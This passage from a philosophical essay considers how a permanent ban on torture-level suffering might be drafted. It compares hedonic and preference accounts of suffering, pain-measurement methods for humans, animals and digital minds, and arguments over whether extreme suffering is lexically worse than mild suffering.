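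Tranquilism provides a more natural threshold. Gloor writes that, at the extreme, a sufferer may want the entire experience gone no matter what it takes. A drafter could use that as the threshold without comparing one person's feelings with another's, though a violent panic attack might cross it for a minute. Below the threshold, tranquilism still counts cravings for pleasure as bad, for the same reason as cravings to escape pain. Under the widest ban, a baker would therefore be in breach whenever the smell of fresh bread made passers-by crave some.

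Tranquilism also has a troubling implication, which other accounts based on feeling partly share. If only experiences can be bad, painless death always prevents further suffering, and an official under the duty-to-prevent ban might find it the easiest way to comply. Gloor extends his view to treat unconsciousness as no worse than the best experiences. He concedes that tranquilism has counterintuitive implications about killing happy people who want to go on living, when killing them would prevent small amounts of suffering, but he says that their goals, or reasons of cooperation, can outweigh those implications. The ban would have to include that qualification explicitly, because a machine whose only standard was freedom from craving would have no reason to add it.

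On a preference account, frustration is presumably torture-level when the frustrated want is as strong as a victim's want to escape torture. Suppose a novelist would rather go through a night of torture than lose the only manuscript of her life's work. Burning it is then a torture-level harm, even if she dies without learning of the fire. The narrow ban, which seemed modest in the hedonic version, would therefore cover some cases of arson and many cases of adultery.

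Without a severity threshold, any frustrated want would count as suffering. When two runners both want the same gold medal, at least one of them must go without. The winner set out to beat her rival, so she may well have broken the deliberate-harm ban, and holding the race at all would break the widest ban. Even enforcing the ban would cause suffering, because it would frustrate a sadist who badly wants to hurt people.

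A drafter would have to say which wants count, and some recent work on well-being offers a start. *A Hedonic Subjectivism* (Pallies 2025) describes a proposal on which things are bad for us when we hate them and get them, as when someone who hates cats has to live with one. On that view, missing out on something we merely wanted need not be bad for us, so a runner who would have loved to win but doesn't mind coming second has lost nothing that a ban should cover. A runner who hates losing would still have a claim to protection, and so would a sadist who hates being restrained.

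Preferences are also easy to manipulate. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* considers a man who loves Sam, his family and friends, philosophy and mountain biking, and a pill that would replace these attachments with new ones. Without the pill, he would have had a happy and fulfilling life. If satisfied preferences can make up for frustrated ones, the exchange could still be worthwhile if the pill gave him enough easily satisfied new wants. Antifrustrationism implies that it would not be, because the pill thwarts his desire to go on loving Sam, and no number of satisfied new wants compensates for that.

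But antifrustrationism offers no such protection to a being whose makers chose its wants from the beginning. They could design a miner who wants only to dig in the dark, and none of his wants would go unmet. Gloor mentions a more disturbing possibility, a person deliberately created to prefer an infinite amount of suffering to non-existence. She would endorse her own creation, and a ban that deferred to her endorsement would permit it. A hedonic ban would condemn her treatment simply because of how it feels.

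### An either-or clause

Each account leaves out some victims that the other includes, so a drafter might use both. The ban could say that a being undergoes extreme suffering if it has an intensely unpleasant experience or if something thwarts one of its strongest wants. The first test would cover hens, and the second would cover agents without feelings, if they turned out to matter morally.

Ajantaival sees nothing wrong in principle with a hybrid view on which feelings, preferences and objective conditions each contribute independently to how badly a life goes. This is workable as a theory of value because someone who holds it can weigh one bad thing against another, but a prohibition doesn't allow that weighing. Suppose a dying man in agony refuses morphine because he wants, more than anything, to be lucid with his children. Under a duty-to-prevent ban, his doctor must give him the morphine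 if the clause is purely hedonic and must not if it is a preference clause. With the either-or clause, she breaks the ban whatever she does, because giving the drug would cause extreme frustration and withholding it would fail to prevent extreme suffering.

The narrow ban avoids the dilemma because it covers only intended infliction and the doctor can comply by doing nothing. Even so, the clause extends this ban to the novelist's manuscript and to the unfeeling program that somebody sets out to thwart, and later generations could not undo that extension.

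Two narrower approaches would keep some of the benefit with fewer drawbacks. A drafter who worries about particular violations of what people want could name them. Niki's list of candidates for a floor, for example, includes forcing someone to live forever. The drafter could also keep the either-or but apply it only to experiences, so that an experience counts as suffering if it is intensely unpleasant or if the being that has it desperately wants it to end. That would protect the hen whether or not she can have desires about her own feelings. It would also cover any alien feeling that its owner found unbearable but that humans would not recognise as pain. It would exclude undiscovered betrayals, lost races whose losers are not in agony, and programs that feel nothing.

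That version still covers the widow, if her grief is intense enough, and the marathon runner who chooses an hour of agony. If the ban imposed a duty to prevent suffering, officials would have to medicate the widow and stop the race. An exception for people who consent would fix this, but it would have to exclude consent that somebody had designed into a mind. No account of preferences described here explains how to distinguish such consent from the runner's.

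## Measuring extreme suffering

Three of the five model bans apply only to suffering as intense as torture, so applying them requires a way to tell which suffering is that bad. The American lawyers of 2002 used a comparison with organ failure, without any measurements to support it. Doctors use better methods to adjust painkillers, and animal-welfare scientists use others to compare farms. But nobody designed these methods to set the threshold for a permanent ban, and they don't all put it at the same level.

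### Ratings and reference pains

The simplest method is to ask people to rate their pain from 0 (none) to 10 (the worst imaginable). A ban could then use a score as its threshold. *How to quantify global human suffering?*, a post about a pilot survey by the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering, proposes classing suffering rated 7 or above as severe and 9 or above as extreme.

A pain rating comes from the only person who feels the pain, but it is an unsteady basis for a law. Hogans, Siaton and Sorkin (2025) point out in *Pain when it “counts”* that single ratings vary a great deal within one person. People also disagree about what a 10 is. *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, 2023) describes a pilot study of wellbeing scales in which most people took the end points to be the most extreme states possible, either for any human or for themselves, while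 a substantial minority based them on their own past experience. If people treat pain scales the same way, someone who has never been badly hurt could honestly give a broken wrist a 10.

One remedy is to compare a pain with other pains that the same person has had. *Cluster headache is one of the most intensely painful human conditions* (Burish et al., 2021) reports an online survey of 1,604 people with cluster headache, a disorder that causes repeated attacks of severe pain on one side of the head. Respondents rated the pain of an attack and of any listed conditions they had also experienced. Attacks averaged 9.7, labour 7.2, pancreatitis 7.0 and kidney stones 6.9. About 72% of respondents gave their attacks a 10, and they were somewhat more likely than the rest to report watering or reddened eyes (91% against 85%) and a sweating face (60% against 49%). This is modest evidence that the ratings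 reflect something physical.

The same people rated both cluster headache and labour, so the comparison doesn't depend on different people meaning the same thing by 10. But everyone in the survey had cluster headache, so the 7.2 for labour comes from women who had experienced a pain they considered worse. Respondents were also rating pain from memory, and people with the worst attacks may have been more willing to respond.

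A drafter could still write "as bad as a cluster headache" instead of a number. Some conditions, such as labour, would be poor reference points. Ratings for labour had a standard deviation of 2.0, so the word covers anything from moderate to terrible pain. And if medicine cures cluster headache, then after a few centuries a permanent ban will refer to a pain that nobody alive has felt.

### Is the top of the scale compressed?

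Gómez-Emilsson and Percy think that a scale from 0 to 10 fails to show most of the range of pain and pleasure. They hypothesize that the most intense pains and pleasures are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest, and common enough to matter for policy. They asked 97 adults to recall their two most painful and two most pleasurable experiences. Over half said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the second. If each step down the list halved the intensity, seven steps would span a hundredfold range. More than 85% described a bigger gap between the two experiences than their own scores out of 10 implied. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that people use the scale fairly evenly up to about 8 and fit everything worse into the last few points.

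If they are right, a threshold of 9 groups together pains that differ many times over in intensity, and the ratings are least informative for torture-level suffering, where a ban would most depend on them. But the evidence is thin. The sample was small, the experiences were recalled from memory, and people may say "twice as bad" when they mean only "much worse". A large gap between someone's two worst memories also doesn't show that the gaps between their milder experiences are large. The authors call their support tentative and discuss six general facts that count against the hypothesis and three in its favour. The Qualia Research Institute's *Quantifying the Global Burden of Extreme Pain from Cluster Headaches* cites patients' descriptions of their attacks as further support. The survey by Burish and colleagues can't settle the matter, because the size of the difference between 7.2 and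 9.7 depends on whether the steps on the scale are equal.

Schuck-Paim, Alonso and Hamilton, in *Short agony or long ache*, reach a similar view from older clinical studies. They use the fitted curves from one study, in which patients described pain using eight verbal categories, to calculate that the top category was 94 times as bad as the bottom one for cancer pain and 496 times as bad for pain after surgery. One reader of the post suspected that the patients had reacted to the words rather than the numbers attached to them, so the curve might only show that "severe" and "excruciating" are further apart than "just noticeable" and "weak". Another pointed out that the lowest category meant no pain at all. If the comparison starts from "weak" pain, the ratio falls to somewhere between 8 and 19.

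In reply, the authors agreed that such scales rank pains but don't measure the distances between them. So the claim that pain "rises steeply" is best read as a claim that the words at the top of the scale cover a wider range of pain than the words at the bottom.

### What people would trade

Another approach is to measure a pain by what someone would give up to avoid it. Garagnani, Schweinhardt and colleagues tested this in three randomised trials with 330 healthy volunteers in Zurich (*Improving Numerical Measures of Human Feelings*, 2025). Each volunteer received one painful stimulus, from electricity or heat, and then chose repeatedly between a sum of money without pain and a larger sum with the same pain again. The researchers measured the pain by how much extra money the volunteer needed to accept it again. A computer carried out one of the choices at random, which gave volunteers a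 reason to answer truthfully.

The researchers tested which measure best distinguished the volunteers who had received the stronger stimulus from those who had received the weaker one. In the first two trials, the gap between the groups was about 1.7 standard deviations on the money measure and about 0.5 on the ordinary 0–10 rating. In the third, everyone received the same heat, some after a numbing cream and some after a placebo. The people with the numbing cream gave higher ratings, perhaps because nearly all of them thought they had been given the placebo. But they wanted about 5 Swiss francs to repeat the experience, while the placebo group wanted about 21.

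These are strong results for moderate pain. They don't carry over easily to torture, because no ethics committee would approve such a trial and the method stops working when people refuse every offer. In Zurich nobody refused the largest sum. A price would also be a poor legal threshold, since a hungry man might accept a small sum for something a rich man would refuse at any price, and the hungry man's suffering would then count as milder. Garagnani and colleagues found that income made no difference, but most of their volunteers were students.

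Asking people how much time they would give up to avoid pain removes the problem of wealth but creates others. Schuck-Paim and colleagues report a study in which patients with chronic pain said how much healthy life they would give up to be rid of it. For mild pain, the resulting loss was 0.04 on a paper questionnaire and 0.16 in a face-to-face interview, where 0 is perfect health and 1 is death. For severe pain, the two methods agreed closely, at 0.26 and 0.27. This agreement is mildly encouraging for measuring the upper end of the scale, though severe chronic pain is still much less intense than the pain of being burned.

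### What the sufferer does

Animals can't fill in a questionnaire. The research group Welfare Footprint therefore sorts bad feelings by their effects on behaviour and attention. Welfare Footprint's *Pain Intensity Categories* uses "Pain" for any felt negative state, including fear and hunger, and divides it into four levels:

- **Annoying.** The animal can ignore it most of the time and carries on as usual, including playing.
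- **Hurtful.** The animal is aware of it most of the time. It still eats and forages, but less well, and does less of what it enjoys.
- **Disabling.** The pain is continuously distressing, takes priority over nearly everything else and prevents most enjoyment.
- **Excruciating.** The pain is not normally tolerable even for a few seconds. Signs include screaming, involuntary shaking and running into danger to escape. In humans this is the level at which many people would choose to die rather than endure it.

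Welfare Footprint's *Frequently asked questions* explains how researchers estimate hours at each level. They identify the injuries, illnesses and deprivations that a way of keeping animals produces, estimate how intense the resulting feelings are and how long they last, and combine this with data on how many animals are affected. Where the evidence doesn't settle the intensity, they divide the probability among the four levels. The table gives some results for the average chicken from *Short agony or long ache*, with longer times converted into hours. "Weak stunning" means electrical settings at the slaughterhouse that damage the carcass less but are worse at making the bird unconscious.

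| Harm | Hurtful | Disabling | Excruciating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slaughter after weak stunning | 68 seconds | 156 seconds | 70 seconds |
| Lameness in fast-growing meat chickens | 224 hours | 54 hours | 0 |
| Hunger in the breeding birds that produce them | 4,171 hours | 1,960 hours | 0 |
| Thwarted natural behaviour in caged hens | 3,036 hours | 324 hours | 0 |

A ban on foreseen harm that began at "excruciating" would forbid the weak stunning but allow the other three harms, including nearly 2,000 hours of disabling hunger. A ban that began at "disabling" would forbid all four. Torture seems to belong in the "excruciating" category, and Schuck-Paim gives extreme torture as an example. But some treatment that courts have called torture, such as beatings over several days, might cause "disabling" pain for much of its duration.

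Deciding which harm is worst overall requires weighting the categories. Suppose an animal spends ten minutes at each level and excruciating pain is between 10 and 1,000 times as bad as disabling pain. Schuck-Paim and colleagues calculate that the excruciating ten minutes would then account for more than 90% of the total. For the weak stunning to matter more than the lameness, excruciating pain would have to be about 3,000 times as bad as disabling pain. For the stunning to matter more than the breeders' hunger, excruciating pain would have to be more than 300,000 times as bad as the two milder levels. Nobody has measured these ratios, and Schuck-Paim and colleagues prefer to report the time spent at each of the four levels separately.

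The most recent work, by Ambitious Impact (AIM), an organisation that helps to start charities, has moved in the same direction. AIM used to convert all four levels into "suffering-adjusted days" to compare projects. In April 2026 it decided to prioritise separate results for each level, because it was so unsure of the ratios between levels, and to keep the single figure for information only. It then announced revised guidance and models for the method (AIM, 2026).

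### What the sufferer would agree to

Philosophers who think that some suffering is too bad to be made up for need their own threshold for it. Brian Tomasik, on his website Reducing Suffering, proposes that suffering is unbearable if the person, while undergoing it, would not agree to continue for the sake of something they value later. Suppose the person has a "stop" button and a "continue" button, and a reward is waiting for them. If they would press "continue" at every moment, the suffering is below the threshold. Vinding (2020), in *Clarifying lexical thresholds*, similarly describes unbearable suffering as so intense that the sufferer cannot consent to it.

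Like Gloor's threshold of wanting an experience gone no matter what, the criterion needs no scale. It also accounts for duration. Vinding notes that a pain of constant intensity can be endurable at first and unbearable later. A limit on the cause of the pain, such as a maximum temperature, would fail because a very hot object may cause no suffering if it touches the skin briefly enough.

Tomasik raises several problems himself. Someone who gets nothing for being pricked with a pin has no reason to agree to it, so the test has to include a reward, and a drafter would have to say how large. He considers asking whether the person would accept the pain if she were to live through all the pleasures and pains in the world, but concedes that this isn't quite coherent and that some people might still refuse the pinprick. He also imagines an agent that would give up any amount of happiness to save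 one paperclip. If refusing to trade were enough to show unbearable suffering, a threat to the paperclip would count as unbearable suffering for that agent.

The reverse error, classing extreme suffering as bearable, is more dangerous. Suppose a martyr at the stake could save herself by recanting but refuses because she expects to go to heaven. Under the test, her suffering is bearable because she agrees to continue at every moment, so the narrow ban would permit her executioners to burn her. To prevent this, the ban would have to depend on whether she would continue for some ordinary reward, or use the consent test only to protect more victims, never to exclude any.

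A person's answer may also depend on when somebody asks her. She may accept a bargain calmly, beg to be released from it in the middle, and approve of it again a year later. Tomasik sides with the person in agony, and says this is a choice of values because there is no neutral moment from which to judge. Later approval is unreliable partly because people forget how bad the suffering was. People also have a well-documented tendency to judge an episode by its worst moment and its end, so adding a milder final stretch can make a painful procedure seem less bad in memory. Elliot Olds suggests a variant in which the sufferer can return to the moment before she agreed, with her mind reset, instead of ceasing to exist. If she would choose the reset, she arguably still endorses the bargain. Tomasik expects that he would choose not to exist.

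### One labour by three methods

Suppose a woman has been in labour for twenty hours. She decided beforehand not to have an epidural. During contractions she screams and shakes, and at the worst point she shouts that she would give anything for it to stop. Between contractions she says she wants to carry on.

A woman's rating of her labour pain depends on what other pain she has experienced. If she rates it 10 at its worst, it is above the proposed cut-off of 9 for extreme suffering. If she had also had cluster headaches, she might well have rated the same pain 7, below the cut-off, as the average respondent did in the 2021 survey.

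On the Welfare Footprint definitions, screaming and shaking are signs of excruciating pain, which is supposed to be intolerable within seconds. But a woman in labour may scream and shake after bearing contractions for hours. An assessor would probably classify most of the labour as disabling pain and might disagree with a colleague about the peaks, partly because the definition is unclear. When a reader asked what "not tolerated" meant, Schuck-Paim explained that such pain can't last for hours without a kind of neurological shutdown, which is a much looser test than being intolerable within seconds.

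Under the consent criterion, the suffering of labour is bearable between contractions and unbearable at their peak. Tomasik's version counts any moment of refusal, so the labour meets his threshold. A drafter who gave more weight to the woman's settled decision would say that it doesn't.

The disagreement between methods doesn't matter under the narrow ban, because nobody is hurting the woman giving birth on purpose. But if the ban includes a duty to prevent suffering, the midwife has to know which method applies before she can decide whether to override the birth plan.

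### Other people, other species, machines

The consent criterion uses each person's own limit, so, like the European Court's relative standard, it would protect a frail person from milder treatment. But a trained soldier would have to undergo worse before the ban covered him. Garagnani and colleagues showed that trade-offs everyone understands, such as money, can make ratings from different people more comparable, but they showed this for averages over groups of about 55 people, while a court has to decide about one prisoner.

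Hens can't say whether they consent, so the nearest equivalent is what they would sacrifice to escape pain. Welfare Footprint's top category already includes such a test, since an animal in that state will risk its life to escape. Behavior is a less reliable sign in the lower categories because prey animals tend to hide their pain. A quiet hen may be in disabling pain or hardly any.

Even a clear sign of pain doesn't show that two species feel the same thing. Welfare Footprint defines its levels by human experience and assumes for now that an hour of excruciating pain is equally bad for a human and a shrimp, if shrimps can feel it at all. Schuck-Paim says that nobody can know whether this assumption is true. Rethink Priorities' *Differences in the intensity of valenced experience across species* concludes that humans and other mammals probably have roughly similar ranges of intensity, and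 that no animal species is likely to have only extremely mild feelings. It also finds that some aspects of intelligence seem to go with a wider range and others with a narrower one, and that there is no good objective measure of intensity. So a drafter can extend a torture-level line to pigs with some confidence, but would be guessing about shrimps.

Suffering is even harder to measure in digital minds, because whoever builds one may control every kind of evidence at once. Tomasik describes a computer that prints a statement that its present experience is worth being tortured for. Such a report is evidence only if it tracks what is happening inside the machine, as human reports do fairly well but imperfectly. A designer could also produce a program that never screams, or one that always presses "continue". An investigator would have to look past the output and check whether the system has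 processes like those that accompany suffering in animals, such as learning to avoid the cause, planning an escape, and being unable to attend to anything else.

For simple systems, it may be unclear even whether a state is bad. Tomasik describes an agent that learns from rewards between 0 and 1. If the neutral point is 0.5, the agent has good and bad experiences, roughly as humans do. If the neutral point is 1, nearly everything it experiences is suffering. The reward values don't determine which neutral point is right, so we can't use them to mark where torture-level suffering begins.

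### How much precision each ban needs

A severity threshold only requires judging whether an experience is above it, not fully measuring suffering. The ratios that Ambitious Impact distrusts don't affect that judgment. A threshold can also work if, as Vinding holds, unbearableness comes in degrees, because there can be clear cases on both sides of a blurred boundary.

Existing methods are good enough for the narrow ban, at least for humans and probably for other mammals. Its typical cases, such as burning a prisoner, are far above any of the lines, and if an interrogator picks a method because nobody can stand it, that is some evidence that the suffering is extreme. The middle band remains uncertain, and the five techniques, which fall in it, would probably divide assessors as they divided the European Commission and the Court.

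Under the foreseen-harm ban, someone has to classify the suffering caused by the ordinary operation of farms, hospitals and factories, and a small error can change whether a practice is banned. The estimate for the breeding birds puts none of their hunger in the top category, but if even a minute of it belongs there, the ban forbids a practice it would otherwise permit. Researchers can use these methods to rank many practices, but not to reliably distinguish a minute of suffering in the top category from none.

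The duty-to-prevent ban also needs the missing ratios. Inspectors who could fix only one of two harms, the stunning or some longer-lasting harm above the line, would have to know how much worse one was than the other, and such estimates are uncertain by orders of magnitude. If the ban also covered digital minds, somebody would have to show that a program's reports, choices or inner workings were evidence of suffering at all before anyone could ask how intense that suffering was.

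## Whether extreme suffering is different in kind

The main philosophical reason to ban only suffering as intense as torture is that such suffering may be different in kind, so that no number of headaches or itches could add up to anything as bad. This claim is called lexical priority. Being able to recognise such suffering is not a reason to limit the ban to it. If lexical priority is true, a ban limited to extreme suffering covers the suffering that matters most, however much mild suffering it permits. If lexical priority is false, the mild suffering the ban permits over a very long future could be worse than everything it prevents.

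### What the claim is and who holds it

Knutsson (2016) distinguishes two strengths of the claim. Strong lexical priority means that any amount of one bad is worse than any amount of another. Weak lexical priority means only that some amount of one bad is worse than any amount of another, and the amount required could be enormous, such as all the horrors in the world's war zones and torture chambers. On the strong version, a second of torture is worse than any number of headaches, while on the weak version it might take a year of torture.

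Saying that extreme suffering is different in kind could mean that it is worse than any amount of milder suffering, that no amount of happiness could make up for it, or both. Someone could think that no number of headaches is as bad as torture and still think that a splendid civilization could make up for one case of torture.

Defenders of lexical priority draw the line in different places. Jamie Mayerfeld gives priority to suffering of a certain intensity and duration, and holds that no number of people in lifelong bliss could counterbalance the lifelong torture of one. Tomasik and Vinding draw the line where the sufferer can no longer consent, and Gloor's criterion for extreme suffering is similar. Justin Klocksiem draws it far lower, between "discomfort", such as a mosquito bite, and "genuine pain", such as a skinned knee. A ban based on his line would cover skinned knees, so believing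 in some difference in kind does not by itself lead to a ban on torture-level suffering alone.

Many people who think extreme suffering is different in kind start from the intuition that no number of people being slightly too warm could be worse than one person being burned for a day. Vinding (2022), in *Lexicality between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering*, adds that nearly everyone already accepts a lexical gap of this kind somewhere. Hedonists think that no number of neutral experiences is worse than one slightly unpleasant one, and mild discomfort seems to differ from unbearable suffering at least as much as it differs from neutrality. He imagines that discomfort comes from activity in one brain circuit and genuine pain from activity in a second. Crossing from discomfort to pain would then mean going from no activity in the second circuit to some, however little.

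This comparison is weaker than it looks because each mild discomfort, unlike a neutral experience, contributes something, and the dispute is about whether those contributions add up. Vinding uses the two circuits to illustrate what a defender believes, not to report a discovery about the brain.

### Mogensen's argument

Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows how people who find lexical priority too extreme may be committed to a striking form of it. He compares whole lives and populations, and he uses "lousy" for lives that are almost but not quite worth living. He has five premises:

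1. Completeness: of any two populations, either one is better or they are equally good.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Separability: adding the same people to both sides of a comparison never changes the result.
4. Torture against lousy lives: some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lousy lives.
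5. Good lives against bad ones: however many excellent lives we add to the world, adding enough lives that are not worth living alongside them makes things worse than adding nobody. This holds even if those lives are merely lousy.

If ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of lousy ones, then, given separability, a single tortured life must also be worse than any number of lousy ones. Suppose instead that one tortured life were no worse than, say, a thousand lousy ones. By separability, two tortured lives would be no worse than one tortured life plus a thousand lousy ones, which would be no worse than two thousand lousy ones. Repeating this step, ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten trillion lousy ones, which contradicts the assumption.

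However many blissful lives are added to the world, some number of lousy lives would be enough to outweigh them. One sufficiently tortured life is worse than all of those lousy lives together, so it would outweigh the blissful lives too. Therefore no amount of happiness in other people can make up for creating one such life. Mogensen calls this view lexical threshold negative utilitarianism, a name he takes from Toby Ord.

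Mogensen does not endorse the conclusion. He thinks its most serious drawback is that it appears to make human extinction desirable, since some future life will almost certainly be that bad. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"* reply that the principle compares tortured lives only with good lives. Someone who accepts it can also hold that killing is a great evil, or that people will do more to end suffering than to cause it. Mogensen grants that the principle is about value, not about what anyone should do.

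He then considers which assumption to give up. He can't take giving up transitivity seriously, and he finds giving up separability hard to accept because the value of having a child could then depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. He finds giving up completeness plausible, but the weaker conclusion that no amount of happiness can make up for some number of tortured lives would still follow. Even if that number is ten billion, this may not be much of a relief. One estimate puts the expected number of future people at 10^28, so there would be ten billion tortured lives if one person in a billion billion were tortured.

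Mogensen thinks philosophers should look again at the fifth premise, that enough lousy lives can spoil any number of excellent ones. Few have discussed it, so fewer have settled views on it. We could deny it by giving each life two scores, one for deep and important things, such as autonomy, and one for trivial goods and bads. A lousy life scores zero on the important scale and slightly below zero on the trivial one. If the important scale always takes precedence, no number of lousy lives can cancel an excellent one. Southan points out in *Summary* that one tortured life would still be worse than any number of lousy ones, but happy lives might be able to make up for it.

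The argument assumes, as its fourth premise, that torture outranks any amount of milder suffering. A ban that ignored milder suffering would need support for that claim, but the argument's conclusion is only about torture and happiness. Mogensen expects readers to accept the premise because they find the alternative repugnant. The sequence argument is meant to show that they shouldn't accept it.

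### The sequence argument

Vinding, who rejects the argument, gives a numerical version of it. Suppose someone claims that burning at 500 degrees Celsius for a day is worse than any amount of being uncomfortably hot at 50 degrees. Ten days at 490 degrees seems worse than one day at 500, because it is nearly as hot and lasts ten times as long. A hundred days at 480 seems worse still, and a thousand days at 470 seems worse than that. After 45 such steps, we reach 10^45 days at 50 degrees. If each step is worse than the one before and "worse than" is transitive, then the last is worse than the first and the original claim is false.

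*Many-valued logic and sequence arguments in value theory* (Knutsson 2021) gives a general form of the argument, taken from Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz. It starts with a list of bads from torture down to mild discomfort, and assumes completeness and transitivity. If some amount of torture is worse than any amount of mild discomfort, then somewhere on the list some amount of one bad must be worse than any amount of the next one down. We can make the list long enough that neighbouring bads are almost indistinguishable. Anyone who thinks extreme suffering is different in kind then seems to have to believe that some period of one headache is worse than an eternity of a barely milder one.

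Vinding first objects that the temperatures describe a stimulus, not an experience. Anyone kept at 50 degrees for long enough would end up far worse than uncomfortably hot. So a defender can agree that the 10^45 days are worse than the day at 500 degrees if one person endures them continuously, but deny it if they are made up of separate, merely uncomfortable moments. The objection is right and gives good reason to distrust the example, but it doesn't defeat the argument, because an opponent can restate the sequence in terms of how intense each experience is.

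Another reply accepts each step but denies that the conclusion follows. In *Lexical views without abrupt breaks*, Vinding (2020) supposes that three seconds of torment are worse than any number of stubbed toes, although one second is not. In his example, enough stubbed toes outweigh one second of torment, enough one-second episodes outweigh a two-second episode, and enough two-second episodes outweigh a three-second one. Strong lexical priority never appears between neighbours in this sequence, even though no number of stubbed toes outweighs the three seconds.

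But this gives up separability. Nebel (2022) explains in *Totalism without Repugnance* that, given completeness, transitivity and separability, weak lexical priority implies strong lexical priority, by the same reasoning as in the first half of Mogensen's proof. If a million stubbed toes are at least as bad as one second of torment, then three million are at least as bad as three seconds. Giving up separability is reasonable within one life, since the third second may be worse because it follows the other two. It is much less reasonable across lives, where it implies that the badness of my torment depends on whether a stranger on another planet is also in torment. So a view like Mayerfeld's, which requires a certain duration, is easiest to defend if one person must endure the whole duration.

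Erik Carlson and Rabinowicz suggest that extra mild pains matter less and less, so that their total badness approaches a limit. This suggestion faces the same difficulty, as a headache would then matter less if a great many other people already had one.

### Nebel's lexical-threshold view

Nebel keeps separability and gives up completeness. He thinks some outcomes are neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good, as many people would say of two Beatles albums. He represents the well-being in an outcome by two totals, one for important things and one for trivial things. One outcome contains at least as much well-being as another if any of the following is true:

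- It is ahead on the important total by more than a threshold, Δ.
- It is at least level on both totals.
- It is ahead on the important total and behind on the trivial total, but its important lead divided by its trivial shortfall is greater than Δ/δ, where δ marks how much trivial loss an important gain of exactly Δ can outweigh.

Suppose Δ is 10 and δ is 1,000, and that we can either relieve part of a prisoner's torture or cure a large number of mild headaches. Sparing her a few hours of agony is an important gain of 2. This outweighs curing headaches that total 100, because 2/100 is greater than 10/1,000. If the headaches total 500, neither option outweighs the other, so we may do either. Sparing her a year of agony is an important gain of 50, which is over the threshold of 10, so we ought to do it however many headaches there are. The numbers are invented, but the verdicts match Nebel's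 view. He thinks relieving a year of agony must come before curing any number of headaches, but finds it too extreme to say the same of a few hours.

The view also weakens the sequence argument. Without completeness, no bad on the list has to be worse than any amount of its milder neighbour. There need only be one pair of neighbours where no amount of the milder bad is worse than the more severe one, and the two may be incomparable. Nebel uses vagueness to explain why nobody can say which pair it is. If we insist that such tiny differences can never matter so much, we can prove that on a list of lives running from excellent to mediocre, either every life is excellent or none is. This is the old puzzle about how many grains of sand make a heap, and people who simply add up well-being face it too. Somewhere on a long list of lives, one life is worth living and the next, with a nanosecond less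 pleasure, is not, and on their view any number of lives like the first is better than any number like the second.

Knutsson's 2021 paper uses a logic in which a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1, rather than relying on vagueness. In one of his examples, it is true to degree 0.7 that some amount of the first bad is worse than any amount of the last, but the same claim is true only to degree 0.5 between neighbours. Vinding imagines a list of a hundred steps on which the claim is fully true between the two ends and true only to degree 1/10^100 between neighbours. Knutsson's formal results are mixed because they depend on how we define transitivity for degrees of truth. The stronger definitions make the sequence argument valid and rule out Vinding's numbers. Knutsson finds nearly all of these definitions intuitively doubtful, though he thinks one might be acceptable. He also leaves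 open what it would mean for one bad to be worse than another to degree 0.7.

Nebel thinks risk is a more serious problem for lexical priority than the sequence argument. Suppose one charity will certainly give anti-itch ointment to millions of people, and another has some chance of freeing enslaved children. If any chance is enough to make funding the second obligatory, we should spend everything on schemes that will almost certainly fail. If only certainty is enough, lexical priority never applies, because nothing is certain. If the chance has to pass a cut-off, two schemes can each fall below it but together rise above it, so that we should fund neither alone but must fund both together. Nebel thinks funding a scheme that might free the children is always permissible and sometimes obligatory. He accepts that we can be obliged to fund two such schemes together without being obliged to fund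 either one separately.

Absolute prohibitions face the same difficulty when people don't know whether an act would break them. The duty-to-prevent ban is the most exposed to it of the five model bans, because an institution that treated any chance of preventing agony as overriding would never have resources left to provide mere comfort. Nebel's solution is also less secure now, because he has come to seriously doubt that incomparable values are possible.

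### The case for adding up

The alternative is to accept the sequence's conclusion. Alastair Norcross has argued that enough headaches can outweigh a death, and that our judgments about very large numbers are unreliable. According to Knutsson's introduction, John Broome and Alex Voorhoeve also distrust these judgments. Nobody can picture 10^45 days. When we try, we probably picture a long, hot afternoon and conclude, correctly, that it isn't as bad as burning. Derek Parfit answered that we don't need to be able to picture the number to understand the claim that no number would be enough.

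Ordinary behaviour gives Norcross's view some support. People drive across town for slightly better bread, and in a large enough country some die in crashes so that many others can have it. Few of us think everyone should stay at home instead. But this support is indirect, because drivers mostly take the risk for their own benefit, and a small risk of death is not torture.

Toby Ord's essay *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* is a well-known attack on views that give reducing suffering priority over increasing happiness. In a review of the essay, Contestabile (2016) reports Ord's surprise that some of his friends held such a view when mainstream philosophers had discarded it. The Center for Reducing Suffering responds with a list of philosophers who have held similar views, including Thomas Metzinger and J. W. N. Watkins, who called himself "sort of" a negative utilitarian. The popularity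 of these views doesn't settle whether they are right, and it matters less than which of them a given objection applies to.

Johan Gustafsson describes two outcomes, one of which contains less torture and is much better for everyone. A view that only adds up suffering can still favour the other, because enough pinpricks in the better outcome can outweigh the extra torture in the worse one. The Center for Reducing Suffering points out that many lexical views escape this objection, since they count the torture as worse than any number of pinpricks.

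Besides the odd result about headaches, people who add up small harms have to accept what Tim Mulgan calls the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion: ten billion people living long lives of unbroken, excruciating agony would be better than a sufficiently large number of people whose lives are almost worth living. Some philosophers don't mind this, and Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson say they can't see why it is repugnant. Nebel observes that the conclusion gets worse if we set a high standard for a life worth living. If comfortable people in rich countries only just meet that standard, a world of people slightly worse off than them could be worse than a world of people tortured all their lives.

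Adding up suffering also requires a scale on which amounts can be summed, as money can. Vinding notes that a hundred people with a dollar each have as much as one person with a hundred dollars, but that suffering rated 100 on a scale isn't made up of a hundred sufferings rated 1. Existing pain scales only rank pains, so they can't show that suffering adds up like money. Somebody who believes in lexical priority has to accept a hidden or blurred boundary, or outcomes that nobody can compare, while somebody who rejects it has to accept that enough uncomfortably warm afternoons are worse than a lifetime of burning. Neither position is absurd, and the sequence argument doesn't refute the better versions of lexical priority. But those versions justify the most confidence when comparing torture with itches and the least when comparing neighbouring levels of pain, which is where a ban needs its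 line.

### What this means for the scope of a ban

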